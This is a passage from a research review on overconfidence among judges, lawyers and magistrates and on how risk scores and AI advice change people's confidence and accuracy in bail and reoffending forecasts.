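| Lawyer's client | Mean confidence | Achieved the goal | Later said they had achieved it |
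|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal defendant | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| **All** | **64%** | **57%** | **66%** |

Lawyers for civil plaintiffs were overconfident by more than 13 points, although many of them earn a fee only if they win. Lawyers for civil defendants were overconfident by less than three.

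More experienced lawyers were no better at gauging their chances. Lawyers with up to ten years in practice were 65 percent confident on average and succeeded 57 percent of the time. For those with more than ten years, the figures were 63 and 55 percent. Years in practice are a crude measure, because a veteran may take harder cases or choose one outside her usual field. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Malsch in which Dutch criminal lawyers who specialized were better calibrated than general practitioners. The American researchers also asked some lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before they gave a probability. Average confidence was 64.3 percent with or without the list.

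Random error would produce some of the pattern even if lawyers had no bias, because the highest probabilities they state would include many that are too high by chance, and the lowest would include many that are too low. Random error is a poor explanation for the average gap of seven points, but other features of the study may have affected that gap. The researchers lost 378 of the 859 lawyers who gave a forecast, mostly because courts postponed the trials beyond the end of the study. Of the remaining cases, 31 percent went to trial and 59 percent settled. A client who prefers a guaranteed $80,000 to a gamble on $100,000 may be content with the settlement, but the researchers would count a lawyer whose goal was $100,000 as having failed.

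Lawyers can also choose some of their clients, so optimism may lead them to take a case as well as result from arguing it. Experimenters can separate the two by assigning sides at random. Guthrie describes how Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) gave undergraduates and law students the same file on a road accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Those playing the plaintiff predicted that the judge's award would be $14,527 higher than those playing the defendant did. Hippel and Hoeppner replicated this kind of result in 2019. Being assigned a side can therefore be enough to distort a forecast. Judges have no client, so the lawyers' seven points can't be used to estimate judges' overconfidence.

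### Magistrates' confidence in bail decisions

English magistrates, most of whom are part-time volunteers without legal qualifications, decide whether defendants get bail. *Conditional Bail Decision Making in the Magistrates' Court* (Dhami, 2004) describes a study in which 81 magistrates from 44 courts read hypothetical cases, chose between unconditional bail, bail with conditions, and custody, and then rated their confidence in their decisions on an 11-point scale. Mandeep Dhami's doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001), reports that all the magistrates were highly confident.

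The Independent reported in *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* that magistrates received 27 cases, plus duplicates of seven of them with only the name changed. More than two-thirds of the magistrates contradicted themselves at least once.

This result doesn't prove that the magistrates were overconfident. A magistrate who contradicts herself on one of the seven pairs must be wrong at least once, but she could still be right in 13 of the 14 decisions, or 93 percent. A rating on an 11-point scale also isn't a probability, so it couldn't be compared directly with the share of correct decisions even if that share were known.

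The ratings show some sign of resolution. Magistrates were less confident when they chose bail with conditions, and they also disagreed with one another more in cases involving conditional bail. If disagreement indicates difficulty, magistrates were less confident when the decisions were harder.

Dhami's thesis also tested bail information schemes, which give the court verified facts about a defendant, such as whether he has somewhere to live. Dhami found that this information did not affect magistrates' decisions but made the magistrates more confident. If extra facts never change a decision, the number of correct decisions stays the same, so a well-calibrated person's average confidence would not rise, although the facts can justify more confidence in a particular decision by confirming it. The increase could have improved the magistrates' calibration only if they had been underconfident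 before, which seems unlikely given how high their confidence ratings were. The cases were hypothetical and the research is more than twenty years old, but it gives reason to suspect that a decision aid could raise confidence without improving decisions.

### Why experience teaches judges so little about their accuracy

People can learn to judge their own accuracy if they find out promptly and regularly whether they were right. Courts rarely offer this. After a judge releases a defendant, months may pass before any new arrest, and the new case may go to a different judge. She never learns what a defendant she detained would have done if released. In a dispute over a conversation, no one may ever establish what was said. Parties appeal only about a fifth of judgments in federal trial courts, and appeal courts seldom reopen findings of fact.

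Administrative law judges get more feedback, because many only recommend a decision, which an agency then adopts, changes or rejects. But Arizona's agencies adopted more than 85 percent of recommended decisions unchanged, and an agency's approval doesn't show that the judge was correct.

Even when judges learn that a decision was reversed on appeal, hindsight can keep them from becoming less confident, because they may believe that they would have predicted the reversal. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich described to magistrate judges a real case in which a trial court had penalized a prisoner for bringing a hopeless lawsuit, and the penalty was appealed. They told different judges different results, then asked which result had been most likely on the facts. Among judges told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 81.5 percent said that this had been the most likely result. That share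 was 40.4 percent among those told that the court had ordered a milder penalty, and 27.8 percent among those told that it had canceled the penalty.

Lawyers also misjudged their results after the event. In follow-up interviews by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, 66 percent of the lawyers said they had achieved their minimum goals, but only 57 percent had. Going by these answers, the lawyers had been slightly underconfident.

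Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested how people forecast reoffending without immediate feedback. They recruited 645 lay people online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and estimated the probability that each defendant would reoffend within two years. Some participants, chosen at random, learned after every answer whether the defendant had reoffended, while the others never did.

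Feedback helped more when new arrests were rare. In a set of cases where 48 percent of defendants were arrested again, participants were right 64 percent of the time with feedback and 62 percent without it. When they forecast arrests for violent crime, which only 11 percent of defendants faced, they were right 83 percent of the time with feedback and 60 percent without it. The participants without feedback greatly overestimated the risk, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare these arrests were. Of their 40 errors per 100 forecasts, at most 11 could be missed arrests, so at least 29 were wrong predictions of a violent arrest. Even the participants with feedback did worse than someone who always predicted "no arrest" would have done, since that forecast was right for 89 percent of defendants.

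Feedback probably helped mainly by teaching people how rare violent arrests were. That would correct forecasts that were too high for all defendants, but it wouldn't help people tell which defendants were riskier. Lin and colleagues reported how well people ranked defendants only for participants who got no feedback, so their results don't show whether this explanation is right. Greater accuracy reduces overconfidence only if confidence rises less than accuracy does.

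Unlike these participants, judges have legal training and years of experience with cases, but they have much less chance to learn from outcomes. They also usually have more information about each defendant, and the experiment tested whether that helps. In two of the four sets of cases, some participants saw ten additional facts about each defendant, such as employment and drug use. A statistical model ranked defendants better with these facts, but the participants improved little or not at all.

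## How an algorithm's advice can raise or lower confidence

A decision aid can affect a judge's confidence by agreeing or disagreeing with her, adding pages to the file, showing how certain it is as a percentage, or giving an answer where she had none. Some of these changes are reasonable, because a second opinion is evidence and a judge who ignored it could be miscalibrated too. To tell whether people react too strongly, we first need to know how much confidence an agreeing answer justifies.

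### What agreement is worth

Suppose a judge has to predict whether a defendant will return to court. She gets 70 percent of such predictions right, and she is 70 percent confident that this man will return. She then reads the report from a tool that is also right 70 percent of the time and sees the same prediction.

If her errors and the tool's are independent, then in 100 such cases both are right in 49 (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong in 9 (0.3 × 0.3). Their predictions match in 58 cases and are correct in 49 of those, so a match justifies 84 percent confidence. In the other 42 cases the predictions conflict. She is right in 21 of them and the tool is right in 21, so a conflict justifies only 50 percent confidence in her own answer. In general, if the judge is right with probability p and the tool with probability q,

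confidence after a match = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

confidence after a conflict = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

The formulas assume that the tool is equally accurate for defendants who will return and defendants who won't. If 70 percent of defendants return, a tool that predicts "will return" for everybody is right 70 percent of the time, but its agreement with a judge is no evidence that the judge is right.

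They also assume that the judge and the tool make errors independently, which matters even more. If the two are always wrong about the same people, their predictions always match and she is still right only 70 percent of the time, so the match justifies no extra confidence. Most real cases lie between these extremes. In the table below, the tool's answer duplicates the judge's in some share of cases, and their errors are independent in the rest.

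| Share of cases duplicated | Predictions that match | Justified confidence after a match | Justified confidence after a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 84% | 50% |
| Half | 79% | 75% | 50% |
| Four-fifths | 92% | 72% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 70% | No conflicts occur |

As the overlap grows, the judge finds her view confirmed more often, but each confirmation is worth less.

The table can also be used to test whether people react sensibly to advice. If the judge always keeps her own answer, she is right 70 percent of the time with or without the tool, so her average confidence should stay at 70 percent. If errors are independent, for example, her confidence should be 84 percent in the 58 cases where the tool agrees with her and 50 percent in the 42 where it disagrees, which averages to 70. Switching to the tool's answer whenever they disagree would not make her more accurate, because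 the tool is no better than she is. The advice can improve her resolution by showing her which decisions are doubtful. But if her confidence rises when the tool agrees and doesn't fall when it disagrees, she will become overconfident unless she was underconfident before.

### Why a risk score is a weak second opinion

A score calculated from a defendant's criminal record mostly repeats what a judge already knows if she has read that record. Suppose she thinks a defendant will miss court because he missed a hearing last year and has another charge pending. The Public Safety Assessment adds points for both facts. When she sees a high score, she may take it as new evidence, though she has already counted the missed hearing and the pending charge. If he missed last year's hearing only because the notice went to an old address, both her prediction and the score overstate the risk for the same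 reason.

The score may still contain information the judge lacks, because developers chose the points by studying how much each fact mattered in past cases. The tool also gives the same result for the same facts whenever it is used, so it can reveal an error she made because she was tired.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gives a rough idea of how far people's errors can overlap with an algorithm's. Lay people in Japan predicted reoffending from eight facts about each defendant, then saw predictions by AI models that used the same facts and were right 70 percent of the time. People who saw one model's advice switched to its answer in about a third of the cases where they had disagreed with it, and ended up matching it in 80 percent of all cases. Their first answers must therefore have matched it about 70 percent of the time, compared with roughly 55 percent if the errors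 had been independent. The overlap was far from complete, probably because people weigh the same facts inconsistently from case to case. A judge who consistently weighs the facts much as the tool does will share more of its errors.

Shared information can also make people confident before they receive any advice. Koriat (2012) reported that people's confidence in an answer rose strongly with the proportion of other people who chose it, although nobody had told them what the others chose. Their confidence did not follow the answer's correctness. On questions that most people got wrong, people were more confident in wrong answers than in correct ones. Similarly, a long criminal record may make a judge sure of her forecast and also produce the high score that seems to confirm it.

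In many courts, the algorithm's score is already on file when the judge first reads the case. If she sees the score before forming her view, the two may match only because she followed the score, in which case the match is no evidence that her view is right.

*The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* (Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami, 2016) reports an experiment in which 32 men, working in 16 pairs, did not allow for any of this. Each man watched two brief displays, said which contained a patch with higher contrast, and bet between 20 pence and £1 on his answer. The pair then saw each other's answers, talked, and placed a joint bet. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each man was right about 70 percent of the time, as in the judge's example.

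Agreement raised the pairs' bets by more than disagreement lowered them. If their errors were independent, a match would justify a rise of 14 points and a conflict a fall of 20. But the pairs had good reason to be more optimistic after a disagreement, because they often worked out who was right by talking, and their joint answers were then correct much more than half the time. A judge can't talk through a disagreement with a checklist, so she has less reason to discount it.

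On 50 of the trials there was no patch, although the men didn't know this. They still agreed about half the time by chance, and agreement increased their bets as much as it did when there was a patch. People can therefore treat agreement as confirmation even when neither side has any evidence.

### More information and more reasons

A longer file can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In a classic study, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a real young man in four installments. After each installment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his attitudes and behavior and said how likely they were to be right. By the last installment, their average confidence had risen from 33 to 53 percent, while their accuracy had risen from 26 to 28 percent,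 compared with 20 percent for guessing.

Each installment made the man more familiar to readers, who could fit the new details into the picture they already had. A risk report could have the same effect on a judge, especially since much of it repeats the record. In Dhami's research, verified facts about a defendant similarly made English magistrates more confident but didn't change their decisions.

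Consulting other people can raise confidence too. In three studies reported in *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence* (1995), Chip Heath and Richard Gonzalez had people discuss a question with someone else but make the final decision alone. The participants became more confident but little more accurate. The researchers found more support for "rationale construction" as the explanation than for the idea that people collect useful information from each other. In rationale construction, having to explain a choice to someone makes a person produce reasons for it, and the reasons make the choice seem better.

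An AI assistant's draft already contains reasons, so it matters whether reading someone else's reasons has a similar effect. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each step. The explanation was either a written argument or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

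| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

In a small group of people, the AI's answer improved accuracy but did not raise confidence. The explanation made them slightly more confident, with no gain in accuracy.

Reasons can also help people decide better if they can check them. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, chosen so that the AI was right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 percent right, while people who also saw its written explanations got 72.5 percent. Those who saw the explanations could compare each step of the argument with the text of the question, but when the AI was wrong, they still found the right answer less than half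 the time. The researchers reported no confidence ratings for this experiment, so we don't know whether the participants' confidence rose along with their accuracy.

### Copying the aid's certainty

Some aids display a percentage beside each answer to show how likely it is to be correct. In the *As Confidence Aligns* experiment, people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the percentages they saw. The researchers asked 270 US adults to predict from eight facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and rated their confidence from 51 to 100 percent each time. The AI's average displayed confidence of 80.4 percent nearly matched its accuracy of 80 percent.

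The participants stated their own prediction and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's answer. Their average confidence still moved closer to 80 percent during the middle stage, and it stayed closer after the AI was gone. The AI's role made no significant difference, whether it advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched. Their accuracy without the AI's help averaged 64 percent and did not change significantly from stage to stage.

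Moving closer to the AI's confidence could worsen or improve a person's calibration, depending on how confident they were at the start. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its figure took their confidence further from their own accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so copying it improved their calibration. Designers might use this effect deliberately. Before participants encountered the AI, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later stages the correlation was close to zero.

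The 90 participants whom the AI advised could also revise their answers after seeing its prediction. Their average confidence in these final answers was typically within three percentage points of the AI's, compared with eight points for their first answers. This is reasonable because the final answers matched the AI's in 88 percent of cases, and a person who always adopts the answers of an AI that is right 80 percent of the time should be 80 percent confident in them. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to decisions made alone.

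No group in the experiment completed all three stages without an AI, so some of the change in confidence may have come from practice, or from people with unusually high or low confidence drifting back toward the average. But confidence moved less toward the AI's among participants who learned after every question whether they had been right. This suggests that people adopt an AI's level of confidence partly because they lack better evidence of their own accuracy.

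An aid's stated certainty can influence people even when it carries no information. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 lay people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and a percentage showing its certainty. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. The researchers balanced the claims so that the AI was right half the time and gave high certainty to as many wrong verdicts as right ones. The percentage therefore did not help predict whether a verdict was correct, though participants would have needed to see all the answers to know this.

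The participants used the verdict 63 percent of the time when its stated certainty was high and 47 percent when it was low. Their confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the verdict's stated certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. This difference is modest but larger than the gap of about 0.14 points between cases where the AI was right and those where it was wrong.

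The participants noticed many of the AI's mistakes. They used 73 percent of its correct verdicts and 36 percent of its incorrect ones. They decided well, meaning they used a correct verdict or declined an incorrect one, 69 percent of the time.

Warren and colleagues also gave some participants written explanations of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Neither kind affected confidence, and the share of good decisions was between 68 and 70 percent in every group. This differs from the result with visual puzzles, perhaps because everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. A summary of the evidence may affect people's confidence less when they can read the evidence themselves.

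People don't always follow an AI's advice more closely when the AI is more confident. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection with a low-accuracy AI, the gap between people's judgments and the AI's generally widened as its stated confidence grew. This may be partly arithmetic, since extreme ratings are far from the ratings of anyone who stays near the middle of the scale. But participants also departed further from accusations of lying than from verdicts of honesty, so the AI's verdict matters as well as its confidence.

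### Having an answer at hand

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what happens when people have no view of their own for the advice to confirm or contradict. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI they used was almost always wrong.

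In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent. The third experiment, with 812 participants, also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Mean confidence | Correct |
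|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 73.5 | 17% |

Without money at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence by 46 points, while the share of correct answers fell by 18 percentage points. Participants rated their confidence after every question, including those they declined to answer, which lowered the average for people without the AI but can't explain the difference. Even if those people had reported zero confidence whenever they declined, their average for the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

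The participants had some reason to trust the AI, since AI systems answer many factual questions correctly and nobody had told them that the researchers had chosen these questions to mislead an AI. The experiment shows that an available answer can make people much more confident even when it is wrong, and that some people give up correct answers for it. Because of how the questions were chosen, it doesn't show that AI usually makes people less accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a similar result from Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident.

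When money was at stake, participants consulted the AI on slightly fewer of the six questions (an average of 4.9, compared with 5.4 when it wasn't) and answered more questions correctly, but their confidence hardly changed. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a risk score does in a court file. With money at stake, people still declined to answer only 7 percent of the questions, compared with 39 percent when they had no AI.

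The size of the effect probably depends on how little people know to begin with. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants classified news articles and could form a view by reading them. After they saw an AI's classification, their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, and the rise was similar whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was completely wrong, the share of participants' answers that matched the reference classifications fell from 26 to 18 percent.

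A judge who is unsure of the answer must eventually decide the case, but she can adjourn, order a report, or rule that the party with the burden of proof has not met it. If an algorithm drafts a fluent finding on a disputed fact, these options could seem less necessary.

### Doubt after disagreement

A conflicting answer should usually make a person less sure. If a judge and a tool are equally accurate and disagree on a yes-or-no question, the judge should be 50 percent confident in either answer, no matter how often the two make the same mistakes. When lay people in the study by Tsuchiya and Baba disagreed with the AI about whether a defendant would reoffend, their final answers were right 49 percent of the time, whether one, three or five models had advised them.

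People advised by several models became more confident when the models agreed and less confident when they were split. The lower confidence was justified, since seeing a three-to-two split did not significantly improve people's accuracy. More confidence was justified when all five models agreed, but not as much as if their opinions had been independent, because the researchers had trained all the models on the same 500 cases.

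An algorithm's disagreement has the least effect on people who are most confident in their initial answer. In the visual puzzles, each additional point of initial confidence on the five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 percent. This is sensible if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, because they then hold firm mainly on correct answers. But an overconfident person will also dismiss advice that could have corrected her.

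Agreeing with someone can make people more confident and less open to other views. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes an experiment in which people made estimates alone or in pairs and could then revise them after seeing other people's. The pairs were more confident and less willing to revise than people working alone, and they would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to the other estimates. The experiment involved human partners, not an algorithm, but a judge whose first impression matches a risk score might likewise pay less attention when the defense lawyer explains why the score is misleading.

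### From volunteers to judges

The arithmetic of agreement applies to judges too, but the experimental results are less certain to. Most participants were lay people answering questions online for small payments. They had no case file, heard no opposing lawyers and didn't have to defend their decisions in public. A judge also knows far more about bail than most people know about the uniforms in a film, so an AI's answer should have less effect on her confidence.

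Professional training doesn't always protect people, however. Oskamp's readers included practicing psychologists, and Dhami's magistrates were deciding bail for real defendants as part of their usual work. The evidence that extra information inflates confidence is therefore more relevant to courts than the film experiments. In *As Confidence Aligns*, the participants who received no feedback moved closest to the AI's confidence. Judges resemble those participants because judges seldom find out whether they were right.

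The effects may also depend on the task. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a tool for planning hospital shifts. Participants liked the AI's explanations but were no more confident in their decisions when they had them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment with simulated parole decisions, found no significant change in confidence with AI support.

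Risk scores lack some of the features that raised confidence in these experiments. The Public Safety Assessment may give a defendant a 5 out of 6, but it doesn't include the likelihood that the score is right, so the judge has no percentage to adopt as her own level of certainty. She could still mistake a high score for a certain one. A generative assistant can provide an answer, reasons and a statement of certainty in a single paragraph, so the experiments on AI answers and explanations are more relevant to it than to a risk score.

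Several of the experiments also measured confidence on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Like the magistrates' ratings, these can show that confidence rose but not whether people ended up overconfident. To measure overconfidence in judges, researchers would have to ask them how confident they are, as a percentage, before and after they see the aid's answer, in cases where the researchers know the outcome.

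## Confidence in a forecast of reoffending

Forecasts of reoffending are among the easiest judicial predictions to check, because records show whether a released defendant missed court or was arrested again. In five experiments published between 2019 and 2025, people forecast such outcomes, usually with access to an algorithm's prediction, and said how confident they were. Almost all the participants were lay people. The most relevant exceptions were 39 professionals recruited through Catalonia's Justice Department. None of the researchers recruited judges.

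### How the experiments worked

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read 25 short profiles of real US defendants and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw predictions from a tool that the researchers had built to resemble those in US courts, which had an AUC of 0.67. The other 250 saw no prediction. Everyone earned $2, plus up to $2 more for accurate forecasts, under a formula that paid best for honest estimates. Courts had released all the defendants, so the results don't cover those whom judges thought too risky to release.

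Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, repeated the task in March 2019 with 1,156 participants, 40 defendants each and the same pay. One group had no tool and another saw its prediction beside the profile. The researchers varied the procedure for four more groups:

- the answer form was already set to the tool's prediction, which participants could change;
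- participants made a forecast alone, then saw the prediction and made another;
- an explanation listed the facts that had raised or lowered the prediction;
- participants learned after each forecast what the defendant had done.

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked participants for a yes-or-no prediction instead of a probability. The 103 US participants, most of whom had served on a jury, read 50 real cases from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, they saw a tool's prediction, with a note that the tool was right for 68 percent of defendants, and could then change their answer. Each participant received a flat £2.

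In Catalonia, prison staff use an instrument called RisCanvi to assess prisoners, usually every six months. Portela, Castillo and colleagues built a machine-learning version of its scale for violent reoffending in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024). They tested it on 541 crowd workers living in Catalonia, 25 students and practitioners of data science, four criminology students, and 39 professionals with backgrounds in fields such as psychology, criminology and social work. After three practice cases with the outcomes revealed, each participant forecast the risk that each of 11 prisoners would return to prison for a new crime within two years. The researchers made up these cases by mixing details from similar real prisoners, to protect privacy. Most participants then saw the tool's prediction and could revise their own,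 but 82 crowd workers never saw it. Crowd workers earned £7.50 an hour, plus a £1 bonus if they ranked the prisoners well.

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, studied the tone of the advice. They paid 215 lay people $2.50 each to rate ten Florida defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, three times. Participants first rated the defendants without advice, then with an AI's score and a neutral explanation. In the last round, they saw the same score with the explanation in a formal, authoritative, casual or humorous tone, or in the neutral tone again.

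The researchers asked about confidence in different ways:

| Study | When they asked | Scale | What the answer covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, first experiment | Once, at the end | 1 to 5 | All 25 forecasts |
| Green and Chen, second experiment | Once, at the end: "How confident were you in your decisions?" | 1 to 5 | All 40 forecasts |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | In every case, before and after the advice | 1 to 7 | One yes-or-no prediction |
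| Portela and colleagues | In every case, before and after the advice | 1 to 5 | One estimate of risk |
| Okoso and colleagues | In every case, in all three rounds: "How confident are you in your prediction?" | 1 to 7 | One rating of risk |

Only the yes-or-no version clearly measures decision confidence. Someone who puts a man's risk of reoffending at 50 percent can't favor either yes or no, but may be very sure that 50 percent is the right estimate. If she then rates her confidence as 5 out of 5, a researcher can't tell whether she means confidence in her estimate or in a prediction of whether he will reoffend. A single rating at the end is closer to an opinion of one's general ability. It can show whether confident people forecast better than hesitant people, but not whether anyone was surer of her good forecasts than of her bad ones. None of the five experiments asked for confidence as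 a percentage, so none gives a direct measure of overconfidence.

### Whether forecasts improved

In both of Green and Chen's experiments, people forecast better with the tool than without it, but not as well as the tool alone. The table converts their results to the Brier score, where lower is better. For the second experiment, "with the tool" means the group that simply saw its prediction beside the profile. The last row shows the score a person would have got by ignoring the profiles and always giving roughly the overall rate of missed hearings and arrests, which was 30 percent in the first experiment and 32 percent in the second.

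| Forecaster | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.244 | 0.250 |
| People with the tool | 0.214 | 0.226 |
| The tool alone | 0.193 | 0.197 |
| Always answering "30 percent" | 0.209 | 0.219 |

A person who answers "50 percent" every time scores 0.250, so the unaided participants in the second experiment gained nothing, on average, from reading the profiles. Even with the tool, participants did slightly worse than someone who gave the overall reoffending rate for everybody. The group that made a forecast alone before seeing the tool's did best, with a final score of 0.218.

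Participants who learned each defendant's outcome scored 0.249, no better than people without the tool, although feedback had helped lay forecasters in Lin and colleagues' experiment. After seeing the first outcome, Green and Chen's participants matched the tool's prediction less often and moved toward answers of 0 and 100 percent. Green and Chen suggest that people began to treat their forecasts as yes-or-no answers because each outcome was a yes or no. An answer of 0 percent implies complete certainty that the defendant will not reoffend, so the feedback made these forecasts more confident but not more accurate.

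Advice made less difference in the yes-or-no experiment. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, and participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions. They switched to the tool's answer in 340 of those changes and away from it in the other 50.

The Catalan professionals improved more than crowd workers did, at least when the tool stated risk as a probability. Among 25 of the professionals, the average AUC, which measures how well a person ranked the prisoners by risk, was 0.64 before they saw the tool's prediction. It rose to 0.77 for those who saw a probability and to 0.67 for those who saw a score from 0 to 10 that compared the prisoner with others. Another 14 professionals started at about 0.55 and reached 0.70 with the probability and 0.59 with the score. Crowd workers who saw the same probabilities started at 0.58 to 0.59 and reached about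 0.67. These figures are rough because only three of the 11 prisoners had reoffended, so misjudging one of those three could change a person's AUC a lot.

### Whether confidence changed

Portela and colleagues made the most direct comparison of participants' confidence before and after seeing a score. The figures below combine participants across the two kinds of risk scale.

| Group | Confidence before (1 to 5) | Confidence after |
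|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, second round | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| Crowd workers, third round | 3.78 | 3.74 |
| Data scientists | 3.55 | 3.43 |
| 25 professionals and 4 criminology students | 3.47 | 3.52 |
| 14 other professionals | 3.59 | 3.60 |

Average confidence hardly changed in any group, although most groups' forecasts improved. If the professionals' confidence matched their accuracy at the start, it should have risen as they became more accurate. If they were overconfident at the start, improving without becoming more confident brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. We can't tell which happened from ratings on a five-point scale.

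Average confidence could also stay the same if confidence rose after the tool agreed and fell after it disagreed. Ratings from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues fit this pattern. Among participants who kept their answers, confidence after the advice averaged about 5.6 out of 7 when the tool had agreed with them and 4.6 when it had disagreed. Those who switched to the tool's answer were not especially confident afterwards, averaging between 4.2 and 4.4.

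Agreement with the tool probably made people more confident, as the researchers concluded, but the one-point difference overstates the effect if people were already more confident in the cases where the tool later agreed. One profile described a 63-year-old man charged with battery who had no earlier convictions. The tool wrongly predicted that he would not reoffend, and many readers would confidently predict the same before seeing its answer. The difference comes only from ratings made after the advice, so we can't tell how much of it is due to agreement and how much to cases that seemed easy.

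The same experiment does allow a test of how much confidence agreement justified. The tool was right in 34 of the 50 cases, participants were first right 60.2 percent of the time, and their first answers matched the tool's 71.7 percent of the time. These three figures determine how often people were right in each situation:

| Situation | Participant's first answer correct |
|---|---|
| All cases | 60% |
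| Tool agreed | 70% |
| Tool disagreed | 36% |

Agreement therefore justified about ten percentage points more confidence. It would have justified 16 points if the errors had been independent, but people and the tool often made the same mistakes. When they disagreed, the participant's original answer was only 36 percent likely to be right, which justified 24 points less confidence. Because the question was yes-or-no, participants would usually have done better to switch. They switched in 23 percent of disagreements.

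The answers that participants refused to change were right only about 35 percent of the time, judging by the study's totals. Keeping a yes-or-no answer makes sense only if one thinks it is at least 50 percent likely to be correct, so the participants were overconfident in these cases by at least about 15 percentage points, whatever they meant by a 4 or a 5 on the scale. They knew the tool's accuracy but not their own, and presumably thought they were better at the task than they were. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because a separate group who gained 20 pence for each correct prediction and lost 20 pence for each wrong one were no more willing to change their answers.

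The AI's tone had little effect on confidence. Okoso and colleagues found a borderline difference among the five tones (p = 0.042), but no two tones differed reliably. In the humorous version, the AI described a 51-year-old charged with drunk driving as "more into knitting than committing crimes". Participants' reactions to each tone varied. One found the authoritative tone "persuasive and logical", while another thought its extreme language made it seem less accurate. Average confidence will change little if a tone reassures some people and puts off others.

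### Whether confident people forecast better

In Green and Chen's first experiment, participants rated their confidence at 3.2 out of 5 on average, and more confident participants made worse forecasts (p = 0.019), both with and without the tool. In the second experiment, the average was 3.1, and confidence was not significantly related to performance in any of the five groups that saw the tool. Another 732 people did a version of the task with loan applicants, and in two of the five groups that saw a prediction, more confident people again did worse.

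Luck may have hidden a weak positive relationship between confidence and accuracy. A person's score over 25 or 40 forecasts depends partly on which defendants she got, so differences in skill are harder to detect. But luck alone is a poor explanation for a negative relationship. Confident people may have given more extreme probabilities, which the Brier score penalizes heavily when they are wrong.

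Participants were no better at judging the tool's accuracy than their own. Each saw a different sample of defendants, so the tool did well for some participants and badly for others, but their ratings of its accuracy didn't reflect this. Most had no way of knowing because they weren't told the outcomes, but even the group that learned every outcome couldn't judge the tool's accuracy or their own. Forty cases may be too few to learn from, or people may not keep a mental tally. In the first experiment, however, Green and Chen found that people could generally tell how strongly the tool had influenced them.

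In Catalonia, crowd workers were more confident than the professionals and students with relevant training (p < 0.001), though the crowd workers' forecasts were generally less accurate. The difference was small, at about a third of a point on the five-point scale. This comparison doesn't show whether individual professionals were more confident in their better forecasts. Of the two groups of professionals, the group of 14 whose initial forecasts were less accurate was slightly more confident, but the groups are too small for this to be strong evidence.

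| Study | Did forecasts improve with the tool? | Did confidence rise? | Did confidence go with accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
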